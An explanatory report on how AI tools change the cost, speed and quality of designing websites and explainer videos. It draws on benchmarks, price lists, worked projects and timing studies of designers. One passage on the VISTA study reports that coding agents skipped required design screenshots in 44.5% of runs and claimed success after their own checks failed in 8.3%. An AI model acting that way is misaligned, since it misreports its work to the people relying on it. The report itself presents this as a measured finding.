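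Coding agents charge by use. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks models on more than a million sessions of real coding work, lists median costs per task as of 22 November. At their High settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $1.55 and took 4.8 minutes, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4.71 and took 9.1 minutes. The top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5.2 at its Max setting, cost $33.11 and took an hour. The tasks include all kinds of coding, so a small change to a web page may well cost less.

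### Tests of generated pages

AI systems can now copy the look of a single page very closely. Design2Code, a widely used test, compares a generated page with the original on text, colour, position and overall appearance. Xiao and colleagues report 90.1 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 93.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates good systems well. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) notes the same problem for tests of visual similarity in general. The same models score lower on ScreenBench, where Opus 4.8 did best with 83.4.

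Similarity scores can also mislead. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked people to rate how faithfully generated pages followed their designs. A common measure of image similarity, one of the five parts of the Design2Code score, barely correlated with the ratings (0.04). A score based on the position of each button and field correlated much more strongly (0.66).

Sites with several linked pages are harder to generate. *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains 193 tasks built from real websites. An AI model grades how closely each result matches the supplied pictures, and an agent follows test procedures, clicking and typing to check that the site works. In *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.1 for appearance on the 66 multi-page tasks and passed 65.9% of the functional tests. Pan and colleagues' planning system, using the older GPT-5.1,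 passed 80.9% of the functional tests at the same level, but only 50.8% on full-stack sites, which also need a server and stored data.

| Task | System | Appearance | Function | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one page (Design2Code) | GPT-5.2 with measured corrections | 93.6 | – | Xiao and colleagues |
| Copy one page (ScreenBench) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4 | – | Xiao and colleagues |
| Several linked pages (Vision2Web) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.1 | 65.9 | Dou and colleagues |
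| Several linked pages (Vision2Web) | GPT-5.1 with VisStateCoder | 57.6 | 80.9 | Pan and colleagues |
| Full-stack site (Vision2Web) | GPT-5.1 with VisStateCoder | 50.1 | 50.8 | Pan and colleagues |
| Full-stack web application (VISTA) | Grok 4.6 in Cursor | 73.2 | 66.4 | Guo and colleagues |

*All scores are out of 100, but each test has its own scale. The appearance score for VISTA measures whether each control is present and in the right place.*

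In VISTA, 13 of 14 systems were better at putting controls in the right place than at making them work. At least one control did nothing in 90.1% of the audited web deliveries. That figure is high partly because the applications averaged about 13 pages with 26 controls each, and a single dead control was enough to count. A local firm's site might have only a menu, a contact form and a booking button, so fewer controls could fail. The way the agents worked is more worrying for a designer who delegates to them. In 44.5% of runs the agent never opened the design screenshots, although its instructions required it to, and in 8.3% it reported success after one of its own checks had failed.

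Many of these results already understate what the tools now on sale can do. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that Opus 4.8 arrived in June, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. The newer models probably leave fewer buttons that do nothing, but someone still has to test the buttons to check.

Researchers assess taste by asking people to choose between designs without knowing who made them. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) collected over 4,000 expert judgments on 300 sites from ten generators. Huang and colleagues had professional designers compare Figma designs by eleven models. Claude Opus 5.5 won 78% of its comparisons, GPT-6 Astra 68%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. The models differed most in layout, and common faults included handling supplied pictures badly and organising complex content poorly. These win rates don't show how close the best model comes to a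 professional, because the study included no designs by people.

Ordinary users vote on working pages at Arena, and a statistical model turns their votes into scores, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes. In a June ranking based on 391,241 votes (Arena, 2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 1,654 and GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, scored 1,593. On the usual scale for such scores, Fable 5 would win about 59% of direct comparisons between the two. Fable 5 cost $40 per million tokens and GLM-5.2 cost $3.65, so the cheaper model may be good enough for a simple site.

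### After the first page looks right

The generated text is often the weakest part of a convincing first draft. In its review of Framer, *top 5 ai website builders 2026* found that the AI-written copy reads like generic marketing and needs a full edit. An editor can improve the style, but only the owner knows the prices, the staff's qualifications and which jobs the firm no longer takes. A generator can also supply stand-in pictures, but customers of a plumber or a physiotherapist will want to see the actual people and premises, so someone has to take photographs.

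Because about half the functional tests on full-stack sites failed, a small firm has good reason to use a payment or booking company's ready-made form, which an agent can insert in minutes. The owner still has to open the account, prove their identity and connect a bank. Someone should then test the form with a real booking, since it can look perfect but fail to deliver its messages. Pan and colleagues measured how often an action failed after the tester had found and used the right control. On multi-page sites, this happened in 54% of cases with Claude Code and 22% with VisStateCoder, averaged over five models that predate the current generation.

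Accessibility means that people with disabilities can use the site, including blind visitors whose screen readers speak the text aloud. The usual standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, requires, among other things, a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. *AccessGuru* (2025) used GPT-4 and two other language models from the same period to find and repair accessibility faults. Weak contrast and missing main headings were among the faults the models most often failed to correct. A current agent with a checking program should be able to fix contrast, since software can calculate it exactly. Most of the studies in *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) cover similarly narrow jobs, such as describing pictures or suggesting local fixes. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) still lists following accessibility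 rules from the first draft, instead of repairing violations afterwards, as future work. A person also needs to try the site with a keyboard and a screen reader, because a checking program may accept "Man with tool" as a description of a photograph even if it doesn't help a visitor choose a plumber.

Agents do much of the work on speed and search visibility. Pages are often slow because their photographs are too large. An agent can shrink the photographs and then run a free speed test such as Google's Lighthouse. Framer's $10 plan includes the page titles, descriptions and site map that search engines read. The firm itself still has to decide which services it most wants customers to find.

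Security matters more once the site stores customers' data. In August Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web application framework, published results on 21 programming tasks. Every model solved six of them every time, but only 8 of 24 attempts to erase a user's account and personal data succeeded. In September Kryukov and Petrov (2026) reported that the new Claude Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, at about $1.19 and a median of 5.4 minutes each. Its predecessor had failed every run of a security task worded like a report from someone testing for break-ins, but the new model can do such work. The software can therefore make routine repairs to a small site cheaply.

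Site builders include hosting and keep their own software up to date. With custom code, somebody has to rent hosting, install updates and make changes without breaking what already works. Dou and colleagues tested how well AI models handle such changes, using 40 projects in which new requests arrived in rounds. Their own model met 72.8% of the requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 met 65.1%. In tests by Pan and colleagues, automatic corrections to multi-page sites broke 1% to 6% of the functions that had worked before, depending on how the system kept track of the project.

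These checks can cost more than the changes. If a firm changes its prices, staff or opening hours once a month, the twelve changes come to about $19 a year at the median cost for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A freelancer who charges $60 an hour and spends half an hour on each change, giving the instruction and testing the result, adds $360 a year. An owner with a site builder can type in new opening hours for free.

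### Three ways to get an eight-page site

A physiotherapy clinic wants a home page, a page about its staff, three treatment pages, and pages for prices, booking and contact. It needs about 2,400 words and 20 photographs. The owner can use a site builder, hire a freelancer who works with a coding agent, or hire a small agency that also writes the text. This table compares these options with a freelancer working by hand, using assumed hours.

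| Stage | Owner with site builder | Freelancer by hand | Freelancer with AI | Agency with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and page plan | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Designing and building pages | 6 | 27 | 10 | 14 |
| Writing text, finding pictures | 12 | Owner does it | Owner does it | 12 |
| Booking, forms and hosting | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Checking | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Revisions | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Managing the job and launch | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
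| Total | 28 | 47 | 30 | 60 |

At $60 an hour, the freelancer's labour costs $2,820 by hand and $1,800 with AI. Twenty agent tasks at the median price of Claude Opus 5.5 add $94, bringing the total with AI to $1,894, a third less than by hand. The choice of model matters more here than it did for logos. Twenty tasks with Claude Fable 5.2 at its Max setting would cost $662 and reduce the saving to 13%, so it would make sense for the freelancer to keep that model for difficult problems.

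At an assumed $100 an hour, an agency might need 77 hours without AI and charge $7,700. With AI, it would need 60 hours and charge $6,000. The agency saves the same 17 hours as the freelancer, but they are a smaller share of the job (22%), as with large brand identities. All these fees fall within Mandy Web Design's ranges for a brochure site.

The site builder is by far the cheapest option. If running costs are similar on every route, at about CostBench's $438 for the first year, an owner who uses the builder pays only that. But the owner does all 28 hours of work, including 12 on text and photographs that the five-minute generation does not reduce. With a freelancer, the owner would still spend those 12 hours, plus perhaps 3 on briefing and feedback. Hiring the freelancer who uses AI therefore saves the owner 13 hours for $1,894, or about $146 an hour. That is poor value for someone who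 enjoys building a website and has simple needs, but better value if the owner's version would have put patients off.

### When late content sets the launch date

Web designers often complain about waiting for text. Smashing Magazine's *Why Content Is Such A Fundamental Part Of The Web Design Process* (2021) describes a client whose first attempt was so unfocused that the project took months longer. The agency HindSite Interactive calls missing content the biggest cause of late launches, and Speckyboy's *Why Do Web Design Projects Come to a Standstill?* describes new sites that lie dormant until the text arrives. Sakas gives the same example from his work consulting for agencies in *No more Content Delays*.

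These accounts of delays are anecdotes from web designers, who have a reason to blame the client rather than themselves, and they don't all agree. Bop Design's *5 Reasons Why Your B2B Website Isn’t Getting Done on Time* (2017) puts slow feedback first among the causes and missing material second. IKF's *How long does a website design project typically take?* lists both as causes, and its estimate of 6 to 10 weeks for a site of 5 to 10 pages assumes that the content is available.

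The clinic's site shows when each explanation would be right. A freelancer can design and build pages with placeholder text while the owner writes, but can't finish them:

Launch = the later of (pages ready, content delivered) + time to finish, check and approve

Suppose the freelancer works on the job four hours a day, and the owner takes three working days for each response, two on the design and one on the finished site. By hand, the pages are ready for the text after 15 working days (9 of work and 6 of waiting). With AI, they are ready after 10.75. Once the content arrives, the remaining 11 hours of work and the final approval take 5.75 days in both cases.

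| Working day on which content arrives | Launch by hand | Launch with AI | Days saved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.75 | 16.5 | 4.25 |
| 13 | 20.75 | 18.75 | 2 |
| 20 | 25.75 | 25.75 | 0 |
| 40 | 45.75 | 45.75 | 0 |

If the owner delivers the content within two weeks, AI brings the launch forward by about four days. Feedback then takes 9 of the 16.5 days, more than anything else, as Bop Design would expect. If the content arrives after day 15, building pages faster makes no difference. Because AI shortens the design work, late content starts to delay the launch from day 11 instead of day 15.

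An owner who can spare six hours a week needs two weeks to write 2,400 words and collect 20 photographs, which takes 12 hours. Doing the whole job with a site builder takes the same owner 28 hours, or nearly five weeks. The agency writes the text itself, so it doesn't have to wait for the client to do it. Working four hours a day and waiting three days for each of four approvals, it finishes in 27 working days. That is slower than the freelancer with a punctual client, but almost four weeks faster than the freelancer whose client takes eight weeks to deliver the content.

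The freelancer can also use AI to shorten this wait. Suppose they interview the owner for an hour, have a language model draft all eight pages, and edit the drafts themselves, which adds five hours of work in total. The owner corrects the text while reviewing the design and takes the photographs in the meantime. The fee rises by $300 to $2,194, still $626 less than for a site made by hand with the owner's own text, and the site launches after 17.75 working days. That is 28 working days sooner than if the owner had taken eight weeks to write the text, provided they correct the drafts promptly.

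## How do video generators change the making of an explainer video?

An explainer video takes more drawing and assembly than a logo or a small website, so software has more work to take over. A designer can now generate the video as a series of short clips, or have an AI agent write the whole animation as code. For a one-minute video, the software usually costs less than an hour of the designer's time. Most of the money still goes on writing the script, choosing among the results and fixing their faults.

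### From script to finished animation

The script comes first because the pictures must follow the words. It takes three to five days, according to Yans Media's *Explainer Video Cost Breakdown by Production Phase*, partly because the creative director and storyboard artists help ensure animators can illustrate it. The storyboard costs another $500 to $1,500. Yum Yum Videos' *The 8 Steps of the Animated Explainer Video Process* explains that a storyboard for an animation crew can use technical shorthand, but an explainer storyboard must also make sense to the client. Designers usually add a few style frames, which are finished pictures that show the colours and drawing style.

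The actor records the voice-over first so that the animators can time the movement to it. A guide from the University of Warwick then describes an animatic, a slide show of the storyboard in time with the recording, which gives the client a last chance to ask for changes while they are still cheap. Animation, sound and revisions follow. Creamy Animation's premium package includes three to five rounds of revisions per stage.

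The studio Demo Duck publishes how long it takes to complete most stages of production. Video Explainers' *How Much Does a 60-Second Animated Video Cost?* shows how a typical $5,000 budget is split among the stages.

| Stage | Time (Demo Duck) | Part of a $5,000 budget (Video Explainers) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and script | 3–5 days | $750 |
| Storyboard and design | 4–5 days | $1,000 |
| Illustration | – | $1,250 |
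| Animation | 10–15 days | $1,250 |
| Voice-over and sound | 1–2 days (voice only) | $500 |
| Revisions and delivery | – | $250 |

Demo Duck and Turbify both sell videos, but at different prices. Demo Duck considers $15,000 to $25,000 normal for a 60-second video from a reputable studio. The four stages it gives times for add up to 18 to 27 days, excluding illustration and revisions. Turbify's *What Do Explainer Videos Cost?* gives five to ten weeks for the whole job, a range that includes the seven-week median in Blasco's survey of studios.

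### Generating the video clip by clip

Many video generators remove noise step by step, as image generators do, but they work on a stack of frames instead of a single picture. At 24 frames a second, a five-second clip has 120 frames. The generator removes noise from all of them together, so it can make an arm move smoothly and keep a jacket the same colour throughout. The jacket may still change between clips that are generated separately.

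A designer can describe the clip in words alone or supply a still picture as its opening frame. Starting with a still gives the designer more control and makes mistakes cheaper. Google charges about $0.07 for a picture from its image generator, Nano Banana 2, and about $0.35 for a five-second clip from its newest video generator, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. The designer can work out the characters and composition in stills, show the stills to the client as style frames, and pay for video only after the client agrees.

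Omni 1.2 generates 3 to 15 seconds of video at a time, with sound, according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). It accepts up to six reference pictures to keep a character or object consistent between shots. The user can request changes in conversation, supply the first and last frames for the model to fill in between, or extend a clip to 30 seconds. The previous version already used up to 10 seconds of earlier footage when extending a clip, while older models used only the last second, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*.

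Video generators now produce clips of 15 to 30 seconds as standard, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). TMTPost's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* reports that Kling 4.0, a Chinese model that entered testing in September, generates 30 seconds in one go. In principle, two such clips would make a whole explainer.

Short shots are still often the better choice, because one fault can spoil a long clip. Suppose each five seconds of video has an even chance of being usable, independent of the rest. Three five-second shots then take two attempts each on average, or 30 generated seconds in total. A single 15-second clip has only a one-in-eight chance of being usable throughout, so it takes eight attempts on average, or 120 seconds. Real faults are less independent than this, and an editor can cut around some of them, but a longer clip still costs more to redo.

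### Writing the animation as code

*EcoVid* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that clip generators handle everyday scenes well but are hard to control, draw structures inconsistently and render text poorly, all of which matters in an educational explainer. In the paper's system, a language model writes a program that draws the video. The program can use Remotion or HyperFrames, which turn web code into video, or Manim, which specialises in mathematical animation.

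The model begins with the script and gives each sentence a label. A speech generator reads the script aloud, and the software measures when each sentence starts and ends. The model then writes the animation, using the labels instead of times in seconds. If an arrow should appear halfway through a sentence, the software works out when that is:

Time of event = sentence start + progress × (sentence end − sentence start)

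An arrow timed to the middle of a sentence that runs from second 12 to second 16 appears at second 14. If the client later asks for a longer sentence that ends at second 18, the arrow moves to second 15 and everything after the sentence starts two seconds later, without anyone having to edit the code.

Before making the video, the software checks the layout eight times per second of animation. It uses the exact position of every element to find overlapping labels, shapes that hide each other, and objects that run off the screen. It also checks contrast and letter size. The model receives a list of faults and corrects the code until none remain. The software then produces the video, and the model checks the overall look in nine frames and makes at most one more revision.

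In a comparison on Remotion, measuring positions revealed 94% of layout faults, while showing the model screenshots revealed 34%. Yan and colleagues also compared their complete system with an ordinary agent that inspects screenshots and calculates the timing itself. Both used the language model Qwen3.8-Max to make videos of about a minute on 60 topics, such as the quadratic formula and why the starting lines on a 400-metre track are staggered.

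| Animation software | System | AI cost per video | Minutes | Still frames with layout faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotion | Ordinary agent | $0.39 | 14.4 | 28.7% |
| Remotion | EcoVid | $0.28 | 11.6 | 5.8% |
| HyperFrames | Ordinary agent | $0.54 | 16.5 | 18.2% |
| HyperFrames | EcoVid | $0.25 | 10.8 | 6.8% |
| Manim | Ordinary agent | $0.49 | 19.9 | 15.4% |
| Manim | EcoVid | $0.21 | 10.3 | 2.8% |

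Spending more did not guarantee a better video. Another system, video-shotcraft, cost $3.58 and took almost an hour and a half per video, but 45.9% of its still frames had faults. A stronger language model helped when it had the measurements. With Claude Opus 5.5, 22.3% of the ordinary agent's frames had faults, compared with 0.2% of EcoVid's.

The fault rates somewhat overstate EcoVid's quality, because they count much the same faults that its own software looks for. A video can also pass every layout check and still be dull. The study compared automated systems with each other, not with a studio. Its topics suit diagrams and formulas, whereas expressive characters would still need an animator's judgement.

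Other systems prevent layout faults by restricting where the model can put things. *Code2Video* (2025) divides the drawing area into a six-by-six grid and requires each label to stay within one cell of its object. *See Before You Code* (2026) plans the positions first and instructs the model that writes the code not to change them. Models can also call animation functions that don't exist or write formulas that fail to display. *PhysicsSolutionAgent* (2026) reduces such errors by having the model look up the software's documentation and use error messages to correct its code. General-purpose agents are moving into this work as well. Anthropic advertises that *Claude Fable 5.2* can create animations and educational videos with sound by writing code.

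### Characters, lettering and late changes

| | Handmade animation | Generated clips | Animation as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Precise control, but slow | Detailed movement, hard to direct exactly | Simple figures are easy, expressive acting is hard |
| On-screen text | Exact | Unreliable, so better added in editing | Exact and easy to edit |
| Length | Any | Usually up to 15–30 seconds per clip | Any |
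| Consistency between shots | Artists reuse the same drawings | Reference pictures help, but each clip needs checking | The program reuses the same objects |
| Changing one detail late | Often expensive | Edit or regenerate the clip | Change the code and produce the video again |

A designer can combine these methods. In a video about a delivery service, generated clips might show the driver and the street, while code draws the map and the prices. It makes sense to keep anything that must be exact out of the generated clips. *More Ads Than Answers* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the betting company BetMGM uses AI for pictures and video but not for anything that shows betting odds.

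Code has its clearest advantage when the client asks for late changes. Suppose the client changes one sentence after the animation is finished. Blasco estimated that redoing ten seconds of handmade animation would cost $2,000 or more. With generated clips, the designer might replace two five-second shots, spending about $8 on 16 attempts and three hours on choosing and editing, for a total of $188 at $60 an hour. With code, the timing adjusts automatically, and an hour to correct the pictures and check the result would cost $60. These hours are assumptions, but code is unlikely to lose its place as the cheapest option, or handmade animation as the most expensive, as long as the new sentence needs only a small change to the pictures.

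The difference grows if the change comes a year later. Code still runs if the designer has kept the files and the right version of the animation software, but a clip generator may no longer exist. OpenAI announced in March that it would close its video generator, Sora, ending the app in April and developer access in September (Skila AI, 2026). Google redirects requests for Omni 1.1 to Omni 1.2 from 3 December, so even a saved request may produce a different-looking character.

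Synthetic voices make late changes easier with either AI method. Google's speech generator costs about $0.03 per minute at list prices, and it can read a new sentence in the same voice without another recording session. But replacing the actor saves little on the original recording, because voice-over and sound account for $500 of Video Explainers' $5,000 budget, and the music and effects still need work.

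Moonb, a studio that sells both synthetic and professional voice-overs, considers a synthetic voice adequate when the video relies mostly on its script, but says in *How Much Does an Explainer Video Cost?* that it can't match a professional's performance. One compromise is to use a synthetic voice until the client has approved the script and timing, and then hire an actor. With generated clips, adding one continuous voice-over in editing is safer than relying on each clip's own sound, because the narrator might sound different from shot to shot.

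### What 480 generated seconds cost

A 60-second video might have 12 shots of five seconds. If the designer generates each shot eight times, the software has to produce eight times as much video as the client will see:

12 shots × 5 seconds × 8 attempts = 480 generated seconds

| Model and picture size | Price per second | 480 seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni 1.2 Flash, 360p (rough draft) | $0.023 | $11.04 | TrustList |
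| Omni 1.2 Flash, 720p | $0.07 | $33.60 | TrustList |
| Omni 1.2 Flash, 1080p | $0.104 | $49.92 | TrustList |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, 720p | $0.05 | $24.00 | Google |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, 1080p | $0.12 | $57.60 | Google |
| Veo 3.1 Standard, 1080p | $0.40 | $192.00 | Google |

*All are Google's list prices for developers, and TrustList took its figures from Google's own pages. The number before "p" is the height of the picture in pixels.*

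Some competitors are cheaper still. TMTPost reports that launch prices for the Chinese model Vidu Q4 start at 0.09 yuan per second, or about $6 for 480 seconds. People who only want to experiment can use some of Omni 1.2's features for free in Google's Flow and Vids apps (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

Eight attempts per shot is a cautious assumption. WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to video models, estimated that matching a character between two shots often takes three to five attempts with an earlier version of Omni. With four attempts per shot, the 1080p price falls to $25. Designers can also test ideas at 360p before making the final version, as TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* describes. Seven 360p drafts and one 1080p version of every shot would cost about $16, if the final version came out like the draft.

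Prices have dropped quickly. Tech.co's *Google’s New AI Video Model Veo 2 Costs 50 Cents a Second* reported that Google's Veo 2 cost $0.50 per second, so 480 seconds would have cost $240. Veo 3 fell from $0.75 to $0.40 per second, according to Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut*. In *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Nangia (2026) announced for Google that Omni 1.2 is 30% cheaper than the previous version.

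Further cuts in the price of generating clips will make little difference to the cost of a professional video. Eight attempts at each of 12 shots produce 96 clips. If the designer spends a minute watching and comparing each one, the review takes 1.6 hours and costs $96, almost twice as much as generating the clips at 1080p. Rewriting the requests takes even longer.

### A worked explainer project

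Suppose a software company orders a 60-second explainer from a designer who charges $60 an hour. For the handmade version, the table uses B2W's estimate of 100 hours and adds 10 for two revision rounds. The hours for the AI versions are assumptions.

| Stage | By hand | Generated clips | Animation as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script, storyboard and style frames | 30 | 26 | 26 |
| Drawing characters and scenes | 30 | 6 | 12 |
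| Animating, or generating and choosing | 30 | 8 | 6 |
| Editing, on-screen text and corrections | Included above | 12 | 8 |
| Voice, music and sound | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Two revision rounds | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Total hours | 110 | 68 | 63 |
| Labour | $6,600 | $4,080 | $3,780 |
| Video or code generation | – | $50 | $6 |
| Total cost | $6,600 | $4,130 | $3,786 |

The eight hours for generating and choosing clips include half an hour per shot for writing requests and the 1.6 hours of watching. The $6 for code would pay for about 20 complete runs of Yan and colleagues' system on Remotion. Drawing takes longer with code than with clips because the designer has to prepare characters and icons as separate parts that the program can move.

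Generated clips save 37% and code saves 43%, both larger shares than AI saved on the logo or the website. The saving from clips is less certain, because another 41 hours of corrections, about three and a half per shot, would cancel it. That could happen if the company insisted that a character look identical in every scene and handle its product exactly right.

Studios' advertised prices suggest savings of a similar size. Yans Media charges about 35% less for its AI-assisted videos than for its handmade ones. Other sellers charge much less. Creamy Animation's AI-assisted videos start at $2,500, and Video Explainers lists an AI-powered service at $497 to $1,997 with delivery in three to five days. At $60 an hour, $497 pays for about eight hours of work, less than a third of the time this project spends on the script, storyboard and style frames. A service at that price must leave out much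 of the preparation, reuse earlier work or pay its staff less.

The company gets its video sooner, but by less than 40%, because the designer still has to wait for its responses. Suppose the company takes three days to respond to each of the script, the storyboard and two versions of the video. With eight-hour working days, the handmade video takes 25.75 days, of which 13.75 are work and 12 are waiting. The version with clips takes 20.5 days, 20% less, and the version in code takes 19.9. As before, these figures assume that the designer works on nothing else.

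Using code, an agent can turn a draft script into a rough animation with a synthetic voice in about ten minutes. The designer can then send the company the script and animation together, instead of waiting for the script to be approved before starting a storyboard. If the company can judge the words and pictures together, this removes a three-day wait and the job takes 16.9 days, a third less than by hand. If the company rejects the script, the designer loses very little work.

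### Productions by named companies

Companies rarely publish the budget, the schedule and the client's verdict for the same AI video. gen-ai.news' *My AXE Commercial Died in a Budget Meeting* (2026) describes one of the better-documented examples, a 60-second commercial for the deodorant brand AXE. In the commercial, a man's puffer jacket inflates from body heat until it drenches a subway car. Director Cassandra Brooksbank pitched it through The Martin Agency in 2021, but its cost ended the project. Five years later she made it with Absurd, an AI filmmaking platform.

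Brooksbank still wrote a treatment, cast the characters, scouted locations, drew a storyboard and edited the result in ordinary software. AI replaced the expensive shoot but not the preparation, much as it does in the worked project. The video was a demonstration that AXE had not ordered, so we can't tell from it how many changes a paying client would have demanded.

*Can AI Make a Sci-Fi Series for $38,000?* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that Artlist, a company that licenses music and stock footage, spent about $38,000 on *The Arc*, a short science-fiction series that relied heavily on AI. That is about four times the median quote for a one-minute explainer in Blasco's survey, but very little for science fiction. Artlist was its own client here too. In *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'*, Seitz (2026) reports complaints about the difficulty of the work from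 David Bianchi and the heads of Fairground and pocket.watch.

Some large companies, including BetMGM, the hotel group Wyndham and the consumer health company Opella, now use AI to produce everyday marketing material in-house, according to Brinsa. BetMGM still has a creative department of 120 people. These companies are satisfied enough to keep using the tools, but they need a constant supply of advertisements and can easily replace a weak one, whereas a small firm may show the same explainer on its home page for years.

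Viewers may be harder to satisfy than clients. Tom's Guide's *AI ads have a new problem* reports an expert's warning that AI advertisements could make people question the product. This is one person's opinion, not a test with viewers, but if an explainer shows a generated app screen whose buttons differ from those in the real app, a customer has good reason to doubt the rest of the video. A designer can avoid this problem by recording the real screen and using AI for the scenes around it.

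## How much time do designers save, and what happens to revisions?

In the worked projects, AI saved 27% of the hours on a logo, 36% on a freelancer's website and about 40% on an explainer video, but those figures depended on assumptions about how long each stage takes. Researchers who timed designers with and without AI found less favourable results. Professionals saved a modest amount of time on some tasks and took longer on others. Clients' responses to the quicker work may matter even more, because one extra revision round can use up the whole saving.

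### Editing a finished design

Only one controlled trial seems to have timed professional designers using a 2026 tool. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 product designers, who design apps and websites, and 50 product managers, who plan these products but usually don't draw the designs. Half of each group worked by hand in Figma. The other half could also use Figma Make, which changes a design in response to written requests.

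Everyone received the same design for a social media app and pictures of what it should become. They had to convert a post to dark colours, add a "Help and Support" option to a menu, and make a comments panel appear when someone clicks an icon. A moderator stopped timing once the result matched the picture.

People who finished the tasks took about 20% less time with AI, averaged across the three tasks. Designers gained less than managers. They finished all three tasks 7.5 minutes (17%) sooner, but this result is barely statistically significant. A second analysis of the same data gives a saving of three minutes, which could easily be chance. Most of the designers' gain came from the comments panel, the longest task, where they saved 26%. On the dark version they were about a minute slower with AI, which could also be chance. That task took designers only about eight minutes on average, so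 writing prompts and waiting for results could save little time.

Product managers saved 35% of their time with AI and were 38 percentage points more likely to finish the comments panel. With AI, they took only about four and a half minutes longer over the three tasks than designers working by hand.

All four authors work for Figma, although an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. The times exclude participants who failed to finish a task, and no experts judged the quality of the designs. Figma Make failed to display some results, which slowed the AI group, so a more reliable version might save more time.

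The website project's figures were based on the assumption that AI cut design and building time from 27 hours to 10, a far larger saving than any in this trial. The comparison is not quite fair, because the trial's designers edited a finished page and the group working by hand didn't have to write code. But if AI had saved only 26% of that time, the clinic's website would have taken 40 hours instead of 30, and the saving on the whole job would have been 15% instead of 36%.

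### Finding ideas and carrying them out

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports two experiments that timed idea generation and execution separately. In the first, 192 university students, 84 of them studying design, made posters to promote a rural county in China. In the second, 120 working designers made advertisements for a farm product from a poor region. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use an image generator for finding ideas, for carrying them out, for both or for neither. Three design professionals then scored the work from 1 to 7.

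The working designers who used AI to find ideas came up with better ones but took about 12 minutes longer. Their early designs scored about 2.7 points higher for novelty. They tried 3.7 ideas on average, compared with 1.9 for designers without AI, but both groups kept about one. For designers who used AI only for ideas, the novelty advantage shrank during execution to roughly 1.6 points in the finished advertisements.

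During execution, AI slowed the experts down without clearly improving their work. Working designers who used it only at this stage took almost 15 minutes longer than those who worked by hand throughout. Design students took 57% longer, while students of other subjects made better posters in about the same time as before.

The researchers think that experts lose time because AI interrupts their established routines. Screen recordings showed that working designers who used AI for execution added or changed 16.3 elements on average, compared with 13.0 without it. These designers also said that the work departed further from their usual routine. A simpler explanation is that a generated picture arrives in one piece, so a designer who wants to move a tree or correct a label has to repair or rebuild part of it. Both explanations fit the extra changes and the unfamiliar routine. Better habits would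 solve the first problem, but solving the second would require software that produces layered, editable files.

People in the experiments spent longer on ideas when they used AI, while in the logo project a generator cut sketching from seven hours to one and a half. The logo designer had to produce a set number of concepts for a client, whereas people in the experiments could stop whenever they liked, and those with AI used it to explore more. An image generator therefore makes each idea quicker to produce, but saves time only if the designer doesn't respond by looking at many more ideas. Using AI for ideas may also save time later. Students who had used it only for ideas spent about 13 minutes less on execution, after the researchers allowed for the time spent on ideas, but the working designers showed no such saving.

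### Illustrators who stopped early

The clearest measured saving comes from illustration. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. They gave 168 of the artists access to an image generator for the second picture, while the other 51 drew both without it. The researchers compared how much each group's results changed between the two pictures (a difference-in-differences method), which separates the effect of AI from that of practice.

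Access to AI cut the average time by 24 minutes. About a fifth of the artists with access didn't use it, so those who did probably saved around 30 minutes. The saving might have been larger with no time limit, because most artists without AI worked until their time ran out. Experts who didn't know which pictures involved AI scored the AI group's work slightly higher, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

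The experts also scored snapshots of the work taken every 15 minutes. Artists who used AI reached an average of 53 points out of 100 in the first 15 minutes, a level that artists working by hand took an hour to reach. The AI-assisted pictures hardly improved after an hour, while the handmade ones kept improving until about two hours. Among artists who worked the full 150 minutes, the two methods produced pictures of similar quality.

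Many artists responded by stopping after about an hour. With AI, 77% spent less time than on their first picture, and 36% produced a worse one. They did this even though the contest offered prizes of up to 10,000 yuan for the best work, and an illustrator on a fixed fee has less reason to continue. A client who needs a decent picture for a blog post can benefit when the artist stops early, but AI saved little or no time for artists who wanted to make the best picture they could.

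### What people make in a fixed time

In other experiments, everyone had the same amount of time, so the results can show whether the work changed but not how many hours a designer would save.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, recruited 36 people, mostly under 30 and from a university community. All had some graphic design experience, but the researchers didn't specifically look for professionals. Each person had 25 minutes to make one or two social media advertisements with ChatGPT and another 25 minutes to make one or two without AI. The advertisements promoted a research group's new website. Five members of that group acted as clients and rated all 105 eligible designs without knowing which involved AI.

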